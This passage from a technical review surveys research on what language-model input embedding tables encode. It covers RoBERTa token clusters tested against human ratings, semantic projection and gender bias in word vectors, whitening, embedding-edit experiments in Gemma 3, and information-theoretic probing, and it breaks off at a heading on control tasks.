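The most detailed study of this kind is by Grindrod and Grindrod, who divided the rows of RoBERTa-base's input embedding matrix into 200 clusters, ranging from one token to 1,524, and read through each one. They set aside 74 clusters as uninteresting. Of these, 59 contained only symbols and pieces of words, and the other 15 were very small and devoted to particular words or fragments.

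They list 67 of the remaining 126 as the clearer examples of words related in meaning, and give the five tokens nearest each centroid. One cluster has "smell", "smelled", "smells", "scent" and "aroma". Another has "laughed", "humorous", "hilarious", "laugh" and "amusing". These two are especially persuasive because they mix different endings and parts of speech, so grammar can't explain why the words are together. Other clusters contain animals, clothing, family relations, military terms, or words for dividing things.

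Spelling and grammar shape many clusters too. Some contain only capitalized tokens, and others only adjectives or only verbs. Four consist of words ending in "-ed" and two of words ending in "-ly". These features often combine with meaning. The list has two clusters of colours and flavours, one with "Blue", "Chocolate" and "Green" near its centre and the other with "orange", "chocolate" and "purple". "Director", "President" and "Senator" are in a different cluster from "journalist", "lawyer" and "politician", which may be due as much to the capital letters as to differences between the jobs.

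The researchers labelled the clusters themselves after seeing the words, and some labels are doubtful. They call one cluster "Commerce", but the words nearest its centre are "transformation", "implementation", "reduction", "evaluation" and "inception", which share an ending more clearly than a subject. Their "high register" cluster contains "esteem", "terrorism", "abortion", "commerce" and "significant". All five are tokens without the usual space in front, which may be why they are grouped together. The researchers also acknowledge not testing their assumption that the words nearest the centroid best indicate a cluster's theme. In a blind test, people could try to identify a word added to each list from another cluster.

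### Testing the clusters against human ratings

The second study by Grindrod and Grindrod replaced these labels with ratings that psychologists had already collected. The ratings covered valence, concreteness, iconicity (the resemblance between a word's form and its meaning, as in "boom" or "fizzle"), taboo (roughly, how much of a swear word it is) and age of acquisition (the age at which people learn it). For each property, the researchers divided the scale into bands one point wide and tested whether the mix of bands in a cluster differed from the mix among all rated tokens.

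Their worked example is cluster 172, which has "horrible", "bizarre", "ridiculous", "disgusting" and "terrible" nearest its centre. It contains 340 tokens with a valence rating:

| Valence (low = unpleasant) | All 8,751 rated tokens | Expected in a random 340 | Cluster 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 53 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | 576 | 22.4 | 117 |
| 3 to 4 | 984 | 38.2 | 149 |
| 4 to 5 | 1,740 | 67.6 | 52 |
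| 5 to 6 | 3,021 | 117.4 | 12 |
| 6 to 7 | 1,760 | 68.4 | 6 |
| 7 to 8 | 587 | 22.8 | 0 |
| 8 to 9 | 30 | 1.2 | 0 |

About 79 percent of the cluster's rated tokens fall in the three lowest bands, compared with 18 percent of all rated tokens.

To find out how surprising this is, suppose someone draws *m* tokens at random, and each has probability p₁ of falling in the first band, p₂ in the second and so on. The probability of getting exactly C₁ tokens in the first band, C₂ in the second and so on is given by the multinomial formula:

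P = [m! / (C₁! × C₂! × … × C₈!)] × p₁^C₁ × p₂^C₂ × … × p₈^C₈

The powers of p give the probability of drawing the tokens in one particular order, and the fraction is the number of orders that give the same totals. With only two bands, low with probability 0.2 and high with probability 0.8, the chance that three draws give two low tokens and one high one is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096.

For cluster 172, the natural logarithm of P is −354.667, which makes P about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. This number is hard to interpret alone, because any exact mix of 340 tokens is improbable. Even the most likely mix has a log probability of about −16. The researchers therefore calculated the same value for 100,000 random sets of 340 tokens, and the value for cluster 172 was far below all of theirs.

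They called a cluster sensitive to a property if random sets of the same size would score that low less than 5 times in 100,000. The results were:

| Property | Tokens with a rating | Sensitive clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 8,751 | 27 |
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
| Iconicity | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |
| Age of acquisition | 10,574 | 36 |

In total, 73 clusters were sensitive to at least one property, six were sensitive to four, and none to all five. The other 127 were sensitive to none, but this doesn't show that they lack meaning, because many contain only symbols and word parts, which have few or no ratings.

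Testing 200 clusters on five properties took 1,000 tests, so a threshold this strict should produce a false result only about once in 20 repetitions of the whole study. But the test seems unreliable for tiny samples. Two of the six taboo clusters had just one rated token each, and a single token shouldn't be able to pass the threshold, because even the rarest band holds at least one of the 1,085 tokens. The researchers discounted both clusters, along with an age-of-acquisition cluster that had five rated tokens.

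### Why the mutual information was low

A very improbable result for one cluster doesn't show how far valence organizes the table as a whole. For this the researchers calculated the mutual information between clusters and valence bands, which is the average over all rated tokens of

log [p(i,j) / (p(i) p(j))]

Here p(i,j) is the share of rated tokens in both cluster *i* and band *j*, while p(i) and p(j) are the shares in the cluster and in the band. This is the same ratio as in PMI for pairs of words. If clusters were unrelated to valence, the average would be zero.

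The researchers report that it was low, and cluster 172 shows how this is possible despite such an extreme test result. The logarithm averages about 1.46 bits for tokens in that cluster, which is a lot given that learning a token's exact band would provide 2.41 bits on average. But the cluster has only 340 of the 8,751 rated tokens, so it adds less than 0.06 bits to the overall average. Most clusters have roughly the same mix of pleasant and unpleasant words as the whole table and add very little. Valence thus strongly affects a few parts of RoBERTa's table and has little effect on the rest.

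### Spelling and grammar as alternative explanations

A cluster can be sensitive to a property without being organized by it. Grindrod and Grindrod's example is a cluster of medical terms that is sensitive to taboo, probably because people feel uneasy about words such as "cancer" and "tumour". They are more sceptical about iconicity, which none of the nine clusters clearly captures. They suggest that short words may have higher iconicity ratings, in which case the clusters could reflect the number of syllables. They also accept that age of acquisition would not by itself show that the rows contain meaning, since it correlates with word frequency.

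Even so, they consider it implausible that clusters organized only by grammar or word form would correlate with ratings like these. That conclusion seems hasty for the concreteness ratings. Adverbs in "-ly" and nouns in "-tion" are mostly abstract, so a cluster based only on an ending could have very unusual concreteness ratings. Some of the 60 sensitive clusters may be of this kind.

Valence is harder to explain away. The words nearest the centres of clusters 172 and 175 are all adjectives, and "horrible" in cluster 172 even shares an ending with "incredible" in cluster 175. But the words in cluster 172 are unpleasant, while those in cluster 175 are pleasant: "incredible", "fantastic", "remarkable", "amazing" and "magnificent". A stricter test would compare each cluster with random sets of tokens matched for word class, ending and frequency, to show how many of the other results depend on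 meaning.

### Clusters in other models

RoBERTa dates from 2019 and has tied weights, so its clusters may not be typical. Korun ran k-means with 40 clusters on whole-word tokens from 11 models, including RoBERTa and GPT-2. On average, a token had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with its own centroid and 0.29 with the others, which Korun takes as proof that the clusters are real. But k-means assigns each token to a nearby centroid, so even random vectors would show such a gap. Comparing the words within a cluster with each other gave weaker and often non-significant results. Korun also found that some clusters contain several pairs of antonyms, which is expected because antonyms appear in similar contexts.

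In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) devised a better test of meaning by comparing clusters with categories that people use. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from classic psychology experiments. For each of more than 40 models, they clustered the items' input vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a chance-level match and 1 for a perfect one.

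Their results for the input layer are hard to reconcile. The main text gives an average score of about 0.45, but the detailed table has much lower figures. Across the three sets of experiments, BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27, RoBERTa-large between 0.09 and 0.24, Gemma 2 9B between 0.13 and 0.16, and Llama 3 8B between 0.02 and 0.04. The table also has negative values for a related measure that can't be negative, so the table's other figures may contain errors too.

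If the table is roughly right, the match with human categories is modest in older models and almost absent in some newer ones. One possible reason is that tokenizers split many of the items and the researchers averaged the pieces. This can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa's tokenizer splits the items into slightly more pieces on average than Llama's (2.30 versus 2.19).

Another possibility is that newer input tables have meaningful neighbours but no large groups. This would fit the finding in *LLaCO* that most pairs of tokens are nearly at right angles. Lee and colleagues provide further support with their finding that a token's position relative to its ten nearest neighbours is often similar across Llama 3 models of different sizes, so the neighbourhoods are unlikely to be accidents of random starting values. But when they compared the similarities among 20,000 tokens in the larger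 Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output matrices, the similarities correlated well between output matrices and poorly between input matrices. "Chairs" could then be a reliable neighbour of "chair" without all the words for furniture lying together.

*Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) shows a much similar picture for the input vectors of Mistral Nemo, a 2024 model. Numbers tend to lie near other numbers, professions near other professions and animals near other animals, but the tokens as a whole are spread mostly uniformly. None of these studies repeats the tests of valence and concreteness on newer clusters, although Kozlowski and colleagues compared human ratings with directions in the embedding tables of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma.

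### The argument against meaning eliminativism

Grindrod and Grindrod wanted to use their clusters to settle a question from the philosophy of language about how much of a word's meaning in a sentence comes from the word itself. Grindrod discusses the sentence "The leaves are green", said of a plant with brown leaves that someone has painted green. It seems true if the speaker is choosing a decoration and false if the speaker is identifying a species. Some philosophers conclude that context affects the meaning of nearly every word.

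Meaning eliminativism goes further and holds that words have no fixed meanings. François Recanati named the view in 2003 while discussing Douglas Hintzman's earlier proposal that people interpret a word from their memories of its previous uses. The psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman developed a network model of comprehension that has no dedicated store of word meanings. In his model, a word's effect depends on the current state of the whole network. The philosopher Agustín Rayo argued that each word comes with a "grab-bag" of memories, mental images and knowledge that people use to work out what it means on each occasion.

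For a language model, eliminativism amounts to the view that the input vectors are mere placeholders. The argument of Grindrod and Grindrod against it has five steps:

1. If a model had no store of word meanings, its input vectors would contain little or no information about meaning.
2. Many clusters of RoBERTa's input vectors group words with related meanings.
3. Spelling and grammar alone cannot explain these clusters.
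4. RoBERTa's input vectors therefore contain information about word meaning.
5. Language models therefore require a store of word meanings to process text.

An eliminativist could object that the input vectors are not meanings. Training builds each vector from a word's past uses, and Hintzman thought people rely on past uses instead of meanings. Grindrod replies that hidden states are vectors of the same kind. If a summary of past use can't be a meaning, then hidden states aren't meanings either, and the model never represents meaning. Grindrod explicitly assumes that models interpret sentences, so the reply won't persuade someone who doubts that they do.

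A different reply seems stronger. In Hintzman's account, hearers combine many separate memories afresh each time they hear a word, with no fixed entry for it. RoBERTa retrieves one fixed row per token, so the clusters do count against the account as a description of RoBERTa.

The clusters count less against Rayo. RoBERTa's rows contain information about spelling, sports teams and politicians as well as meaning, which looks much like a grab-bag. The clusters rule out the idea that the rows are empty placeholders, but they don't show that the rows contain word meanings in the narrower sense that Rayo rejects.

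RoBERTa provides strong evidence that the rows contain some information about meaning. Words for smell group together across parts of speech, as do words for humour, and pleasant adjectives separate from unpleasant ones. The evidence from clusters is much weaker for newer models with separate input matrices.

The researchers conclude that language models "still require a lexical store", but this does not follow from the clusters, which only show that information is present. In a model like RoBERTa, which uses the same table for input and output, some of that information may serve only the output. Grindrod cites a 2022 experiment in which word2vec vectors replaced a transformer's input vectors with no loss of accuracy at classifying documents. This shows that a model can work with input vectors that contain word meaning, but to show that it needs them, researchers have to remove the meaning.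 *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* describes a model trained with fixed input vectors that group tokens by length instead of meaning.

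## Directions in the embedding space that match human ratings

Clusters show which tokens have similar rows, but many properties of words vary by degree. Most people would rate "puppies" as kinder than "chair", and "chair" as kinder than "thief". To test whether an embedding table contains this order, researchers look for a direction that runs from "cruel" to "kind" and measure how far each word's row extends along it. This method, called semantic projection, can reveal order among words that form no cluster, so it suits newer models, whose rows are mostly at right angles to each other.

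### How semantic projection works

The researcher chooses several pairs of antonyms for a scale. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the vector of the negative word **n** from that of the positive word **p** and divides the difference by its own length. The average over all *N* pairs is the direction:

**d** = (1/N) Σ (**p**ⱼ − **n**ⱼ) / ‖**p**ⱼ − **n**ⱼ‖

A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its vector and **d**. Kozlowski and colleagues used this version with ten pairs per scale. Here is an example with two pairs, two dimensions and invented values:

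| Word | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| kind | 4 | 2 |
| cruel | 4 | −2 |
| gentle | 6 | 2 |
| brutal | 2 | −1 |
| puppies | 4 | 3 |
| thief | 4 | −3 |

"Kind" minus "cruel" is (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1) after division by its length. "Gentle" minus "brutal" is (4, 3), which has length 5 and becomes (0.8, 0.6). Their average is **d** = (0.4, 0.8), with a length of 0.894. The scores are:

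- puppies: (4×0.4 + 3×0.8) / (5 × 0.894) = 0.89
- thief: (4×0.4 − 3×0.8) / (5 × 0.894) = −0.18

Comparing each word with "kind" alone would work less well. All six vectors have a positive first entry, so even "thief" has a cosine of 0.45 with "kind". Real word vectors often share a large common component like this. Subtracting one antonym's vector from the other's cancels the shared component, which is the reason *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) gives for doing so. A word that scores zero isn't necessarily neutral, so researchers usually test whether the scores rise and fall with human ratings across many words.

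### Social bias in static word embeddings

The method comes from research on static word embeddings, much of it about stereotypes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and projected the vectors for occupation names onto the result. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. Ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, male or neutral, and the projections had a rank correlation of 0.51 with their judgements. GloVe vectors trained on web pages gave a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two sets of projections.

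The vector for "nurse" is closer to the female words than to the male words, though counting which words occur together would have given a different result. "Male nurse" is several times as common in text as "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what they expect readers to assume. The vector reflects all the contexts of "nurse", not only these phrases.

A single pair of words gives a noisy direction. "Man", for example, can also mean people in general, or be a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, such as "daughter" and "son", and used the main pattern shared by the ten differences. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with this direction was 0.08. Two random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, though the researchers consider 0.08 substantial. The order of the occupations is more convincing evidence of bias than this average.

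Gender can also affect the similarity between two words that are both neutral by definition. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and removing the gender direction eliminated about 67 percent of its similarity to "softball". One method for reducing bias removes this direction from neutral words. For a gender direction **g** of length 1, it replaces a neutral word's vector **w** with **w** − (**w** · **g**) **g** and restores its length, which leaves the vector at right angles to **g**. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender component.

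In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, modelled on a psychological test of people's implicit associations. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) gives its formula. For a word *w* and two sets of words A and B, such as career words and family words, the association is

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of *w* with the words in A − average cosine of *w* with the words in B

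If all vectors have length 1, this equals the dot product of **w** with the average of A minus the average of B, so it is another projection onto a difference. The test then compares the average associations of two groups of target words. Male names and words such as "boy" were more strongly associated with careers, and female names and words with family. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports that Caliskan and her co-authors also found European-American names closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias, which is a reason for caution about the size of such results.

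Sociologists have since used the method to study culture more broadly. In 2019, Kozlowski, Matt Taddy and James Evans projected words onto directions for class, gender and status, as Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) recount in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. Later work tracked the angle between the gender and intelligence directions in embeddings from successive periods to show how the association between them had changed.

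### Physical and other features of objects

In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested whether the method works for ordinary knowledge about things. They combined nine categories, such as animals, cities and clothing, with features such as size, danger and cost, for 52 category-feature pairs. For size, they averaged the nine differences between each of "large", "big" and "huge" and each of "small", "little" and "tiny". About 25 people rated the items in each experiment, and they compared these ratings with projections in GloVe.

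The median correlation was 0.47, but results varied widely. The correlation was 0.94 for first names rated by gender, −0.15 for cities rated by cost, and −0.12 for professions rated by whether people work indoors or outdoors. Disagreement among the raters explains little of this. When the researchers split the raters in half, the average ratings from each half usually agreed closely, with a median reliability of 0.94. Adjusting for reliability raised the median correlation only to 0.52.

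Words from both ends of the scale were needed. Using only one end, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", lowered the median correlation to 0.06. Averaging several antonym pairs also makes sense, because pairs for the same feature agree only loosely. In an earlier version of the study, *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), the average cosine between one pair's difference vector and the mean of the other eight for the same feature was 0.53, compared with 0.10 for differences belonging to another feature.

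### The semantic differential

To study language models, Kozlowski and colleagues used ratings from a semantic differential, a survey that asks people to rate words on scales between opposites such as kind and cruel. The scales need not apply literally, so respondents may have to decide how kind or cruel winter is. Answers to such surveys largely reduce to three dimensions: evaluation, potency and activity.

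Kozlowski and Boutyline trace the survey's words and many of its scales to a 1958 study by James Jenkins, Wallace Russell and George Suci. The psychologists chose 20 scales to cover as much of word meaning as possible, and 360 words whose ratings had varied widely in other psychological inventories. Charles Osgood and his colleagues identified the three dimensions. Studies in many countries found the same three, and some psychologists think they may be universal.

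Boutyline and Ethan Johnston recently repeated the survey with 1,750 people who roughly matched the US population, and added new scales. Each person rated only part of the list, and each word received an average of 24 ratings per scale.

### Ratings and directions in language models

Kozlowski and colleagues compared this survey with the input embedding tables of Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They checked the results on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They dropped the 59 of the 360 words that were not single tokens, which left 301. They also dropped 12 of the 40 scales, which left 28. Reasons included two scales being too similar and ratings varying too much, as they did for liberal versus conservative.

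In Gemma 3, the correlations between ratings and projections ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales, so the projections accounted for about 9 to 49 percent of the variation in ratings. The correlations were moderately weaker in Llama and Qwen. The input tables of these newer models therefore contain information about connotation, even though earlier studies found little sign of large groups of related words in some input tables.

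The choice of words may make the agreement look stronger than it is across the whole vocabulary, because words with widely varying ratings are easier to put in order than words that people rate as neutral on most scales. The rated words also include "slow" and "calm", which each name one end of a scale. If "slow" helps define the slow-fast direction, it is almost guaranteed to score near the slow end. Probably only a few of the 301 words have this problem, but leaving them out would make the test cleaner.

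The researchers then looked at how the scales relate to each other. For example, people who rate a thing as soft also tend to rate it as kind. For each of the 378 pairs of the 28 scales, the researchers calculated one correlation from the survey ratings and another from the projections of the 301 words in Gemma 3 12B. The two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, or 0.73 when the projections covered the model's whole vocabulary.

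Similarly, many of the directions were almost at right angles to each other, with cosines below 0.05, but a large share had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. These cosines had a correlation of 0.76 with the survey's correlations, so the overlaps follow the associations that people make. Lack of space does not explain them, because a table with thousands of dimensions has room for 28 directions at right angles.

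### How the components compare with evaluation, potency and activity

Kozlowski and colleagues used principal components analysis to find the main dimensions. This method finds the weighted combination of scales on which words differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first three components accounted for between 40 and 55 percent of the variance in the language models, and an even larger share in the survey. If all 28 scales were unrelated, three components would account for about 11 percent. Chance correlations in a sample of 301 words would raise that figure somewhat, but not to 40.

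| Component | Survey | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Evaluation: "fraud" and "thief" against "graceful" and "peace" | Evaluation: bad-good is the strongest scale |
| Second | Potency: "lazy" and "soft" against "sword" and "army" | Vibrancy: "plain", "slow" and "base" against "spicy", "fiery" and "charming" |
| Third | Activity: "tornado", "child" and "puppies" against "plain", "chair" and "box" | Roughly activity: "rapid" and "danger" against "calm" and "slow" |

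Gemma 3's second component departs from Osgood's scheme. Its strongest scales are blank-colorful and bland-savory, which have little to do with strength, and the researchers call it "vibrancy" instead of potency. Labelling the survey's components also took judgement. The strongest scales in the survey's second component are passive-active and slow-fast, which suggest activity, but the researchers chose potency because of the words at each end. The evidence for a shared evaluation dimension is therefore much better than the evidence that language models reproduce all three of Osgood's dimensions.

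### Whitening

When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the table and repeated the comparison with human ratings, the average correlation fell by about 20 percent. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives the rows the same spread in every direction. It multiplies each row by **Σ**^(−1/2), where **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the rows, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.

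Suppose an embedding table has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 4 and 1. Whitening divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so it halves the first entry of every vector and leaves the second unchanged. If the kind-cruel direction is (2, 1) and the soft-hard direction is (2, −1), their cosine is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. After whitening, they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.

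This removes an overlap that people's ratings also have, and the researchers say that is why agreement falls. Noise may also reduce agreement. Whitening magnifies the directions in which rows vary least, and if those contain mostly noise, the projections become noisier.

The argument for whitening comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A model's next-token probabilities depend on the dot products between the last hidden state **h** and the output rows **u**. If you multiply every output row by an invertible matrix **A**, and every last hidden state by the transpose of the inverse of **A**, the dot products stay the same:

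(**A**⁻ᵀ**h**) · (**A****u**) = **h** · **u**

The probabilities don't change, but the cosines between output rows generally do. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it gives no obvious reason to trust one set of cosines over another.

Park and colleagues therefore add a principle of their own. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are an example, because "king", "queen" and the French "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. They propose measuring angles so that separable concepts are at right angles. They also assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept reveals little about its value on the other. From this they derive a family of suitable measures. The one they use for two directions **a** and **b** is

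**a**ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ **b**

which is the ordinary dot product after whitening. They acknowledge having no principle that singles it out from the rest of the family.

The measure worked well for changing a model's predictions. In Llama 2 7B, the researchers used it to turn a male-female direction in the output matrix into a vector they could add to the last hidden state. After the prompt "Long live the", adding the vector made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king", without affecting the relative probabilities of "King" and "king". Ordinary dot products also kept most separable concepts apart in Llama 2, but not in Gemma-2B.

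However, right angles after whitening are weak evidence about meaning. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique from December 2024, applied the same transformation to Gemma-2B and found that the vectors for joy and sadness were nearly at right angles, although opposites should point in opposite directions. It also found near-right angles for categories of random objects and in a table of random numbers. In 2,048 dimensions, most random vectors are almost at right angles to each other, and whitening pushes trained vectors towards the same arrangement.

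Researchers still use the measure, for example in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026). Which version is better depends on the purpose. Whitening helps with changing one property of a model's output while leaving others alone. It removes too much for comparison with human ratings, because people associate softness with kindness even though the two can vary separately. The argument about arbitrary cosines concerns the output matrix, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a separate input table.

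### Moving a word along a direction

A correlation with ratings does not show whether the model uses the information. To test this, Kozlowski and colleagues changed input vectors and observed the model's answers. They first asked the model whether it associated a word, such as "winter", more with "kind" or with "cruel". They took the model's probabilities for these two answers as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. For each scale, they averaged the results over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the two words.

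Next they moved the row for "winter" along a different direction, such as ugly-beautiful. With **d̂** for that direction scaled to length 1, the new row was

**w**′ = **w** + 0.35 ‖**w**‖ **d̂**

which they then rescaled to its original length. For a word that starts at right angles to the direction, this raises the cosine with the direction from 0 to 0.33. The new row still has a cosine of 0.94 with the old one, and the researchers' preliminary trials suggested that the word kept its basic meaning. They made the same edit in the opposite direction as well, and repeated the procedure for all the words and scales.

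If the model's answers depend on a word's position along these directions, the cosine of the angle between two directions predicts the side effects of moving the word along one of them. Before rescaling, moving **w** by 0.35 ‖**w**‖ along one direction also moves it along the other by 0.35 ‖**w**‖ times that cosine, so 30% of the movement carries over when the cosine is 0.3 and none when it is 0.

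As predicted, moving the vector for "winter" in the "beautiful" direction also made the model more likely to call winter kind, and such side effects were larger for scales whose directions had a higher cosine with the one being changed. In Gemma 3 1B, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. They were smaller in the 12B and 27B models but still clearly increased with the cosine. General damage to the word's vector would not produce this pattern, so the experiment is good evidence that later parts of the model respond to these directions in the input.

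If moving a word's embedding along a direction changes the model's ratings of that word, this doesn't show that the model normally gets the word's connotations from that direction. Moving "winter" along the ugly-beautiful direction brings it closer to the embedding of "beautiful". The model may then respond much as it would to the phrase "beautiful winter", which it would probably also rate as kinder. For an unedited word, the transformer blocks could supply the connotation without using the word's small component along the direction. A more direct test would remove that component and measure whether the model's ratings become less like people's.

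### Tied weights and larger models

Because Gemma's weights are tied, editing a word's row changes the output layer too. This raises the possibility that the edit affected the answers without passing through the transformer blocks. For most words it could not have done so. The output row for "winter" affects only the score of "winter" as a next word, while the experiment compares "kind" with "cruel":

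p(kind) / (p(kind) + p(cruel)) = 1 / (1 + e^(logit(cruel) − logit(kind)))

The logit for "winter" doesn't appear in this formula. But some rated words, such as "calm" and "slow", are also possible answers, and for these the edit changes one of the two logits directly.

Broadly similar results across the three model families suggest that the directions don't depend on weight tying, which means using the same matrix for input and output embeddings. All three Gemma 3 models tie their weights, as do the smallest Llama and Qwen models in the study, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B have separate matrices. Tying may still make the directions clearer, since Press and Wolf found that tied rows match human judgements better than separate input rows do. The weaker relationships in Llama and Qwen are consistent with this, although these families also differ from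 Gemma in training data and vocabulary.

Kozlowski and Boutyline later ran a similar experiment without editing any weights. They shifted vectors in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, only at the positions of the rated word. Side effects again grew with the cosine between directions, but effects in the 70B model were roughly ten times smaller, including the effect on the scale the researchers were trying to change. They conclude that the larger model is less affected by this kind of edit in general, and that its scales are not necessarily more independent of each other.

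## What it shows when a trained probe predicts a word's properties

Semantic projection computes a direction from pairs of antonyms and uses human ratings only to check the result. A trained probe learns from the ratings which pattern in the rows predicts them best. It can find information that no pair of antonyms would reveal, but it can also predict the ratings for reasons unrelated to meaning.

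### The identity problem

Every row of a trained embedding matrix is different, so each row identifies its token. A program that recognizes (2, 1, 2) as the row for "dog" can look up any fact about the word in a list, such as that it names an animal or that it has three letters. This would work just as well if the rows held random numbers. A probe's perfect score on the words it was trained on may therefore show only that no two rows are the same.

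Testing on new words removes most of this problem. In *Feature2Vec*, Derby, Miller and Devereux (2019) trained a model to match GloVe vectors with properties that people had listed for 400 nouns. The model recovered 91 percent of the properties of those nouns. It recovered only 35 percent for 141 nouns left out of training, and only this second figure is evidence about how GloVe arranges words.

The probe also has to be simple. A probe with a built-in copy of the table and a dictionary could match a vector to its word and look the word up, so it could answer correctly even about words outside its training data. The claim that the table contains X is therefore useful only if it means that a simple probe, trained on some words, predicts X for others. Many researchers use a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

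### Information and accessibility

Information theory makes the problem precise. The entropy of a property, H(T), measures in bits how uncertain its value is. Mutual information, which Grindrod and Grindrod calculated for clusters and valence, is the part of this uncertainty that a vector R removes:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Suppose someone picks "dog", "cat", "saw" or "the" at random, and T is whether the word names an animal. Half of the words do, so H(T) is 1 bit. Each row identifies its word, so knowing the row leaves no uncertainty about T, and the mutual information between the row and T is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if the rows were one-hot vectors or random numbers, so mutual information can't show whether training put any meaning into the table.

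Deeper layers don't escape the problem. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that computing something from R cannot add information about T:

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

If a model processes the single word "dog", it computes every hidden state from that word's row, using weights that are the same for every word. No hidden state can then contain more information than the row does about the word's identity or properties. The transformer blocks can supply facts about dogs that are stored in their weights, but the row determines which facts they supply, so the blocks can only make the word's properties easier to extract. In a longer text, a hidden state also receives information from other words, so it can contain more than its own word's row.

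Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that someone is able to use:

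I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T) is the lowest average loss a predictor in V can achieve without the vector, and H_V(T | R) is the lowest with it. If V contains every possible function, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a numerical property, with errors of a fixed size, the difference is proportional to R², the share of the variation that a linear regression explains. Unlike mutual information, this difference can increase with processing, such as decrypting a message. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features computed from text, which create no new information but can make existing information more usable.

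A linear probe of concreteness thus measures how well a linear predictor can recover concreteness from word embeddings. This is reasonable to measure in an embedding table because the matrices in the first transformer block also compute weighted sums of a vector's entries.

### The dispute over larger probes

The usual advice is to keep probes simple. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. If the aim of probing is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex it is. A probe's average loss is

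loss = H(T | R) + KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. KL is never negative, so H(T) minus the loss is never more than the mutual information, and a better probe gives a closer estimate. In their view there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation containing the answer.

They then argued that, on this view, researchers would learn something about the language from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly never produces exactly the same vector for two different sentences, so in principle someone could reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. By the data-processing inequality, the vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They recommended that researchers instead rigorously define how easy information is to extract.

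Their own experiments show why this is necessary. In English text, the uncertainty about a word's grammatical class was 3.61 bits. Their probe reduced this to 0.64 bits when it had to learn a vector for each word from scratch, so knowing only which word it was removed 82 percent of the uncertainty. The uncertainty fell to 0.39 bits with fastText vectors and to 0.23 with the hidden states of a multilingual BERT. FastText vectors identify familiar words no more precisely than the learned vectors do. They probably helped because the probe could apply what it learned about one word to others with similar vectors, including words absent from its training text. In six of the eleven languages tested, the probe did no better with BERT than with fastText, even though BERT's hidden states can't contain less information than the words alone.

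Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task is valid after all. They wrote the loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

A probe's loss can be low because mutual information is high or because the KL divergence is low. Any two embedding tables with the same vocabulary and distinct rows have the same mutual information with a property of words, so a difference in loss between them can come only from the KL divergence. If a probe does better on a trained table than on a random one, the same information is therefore more accessible to the probe in the trained table.

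In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the earlier approach to account for how much data the probe has. When predicting grammatical class, a probe learned much more slowly from random word vectors than from fastText vectors, but with enough examples the random vectors came close to fastText, most clearly in English. They also found that a good representation can do harm when data is scarce. With few examples, a probe using vectors from BERT and similar models overfitted and predicted grammatical relations worse than guessing from how common each label was. Overfitting is a concern for word properties because many datasets of human judgements cover only a few hundred words.

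### Control tasks and selectivity

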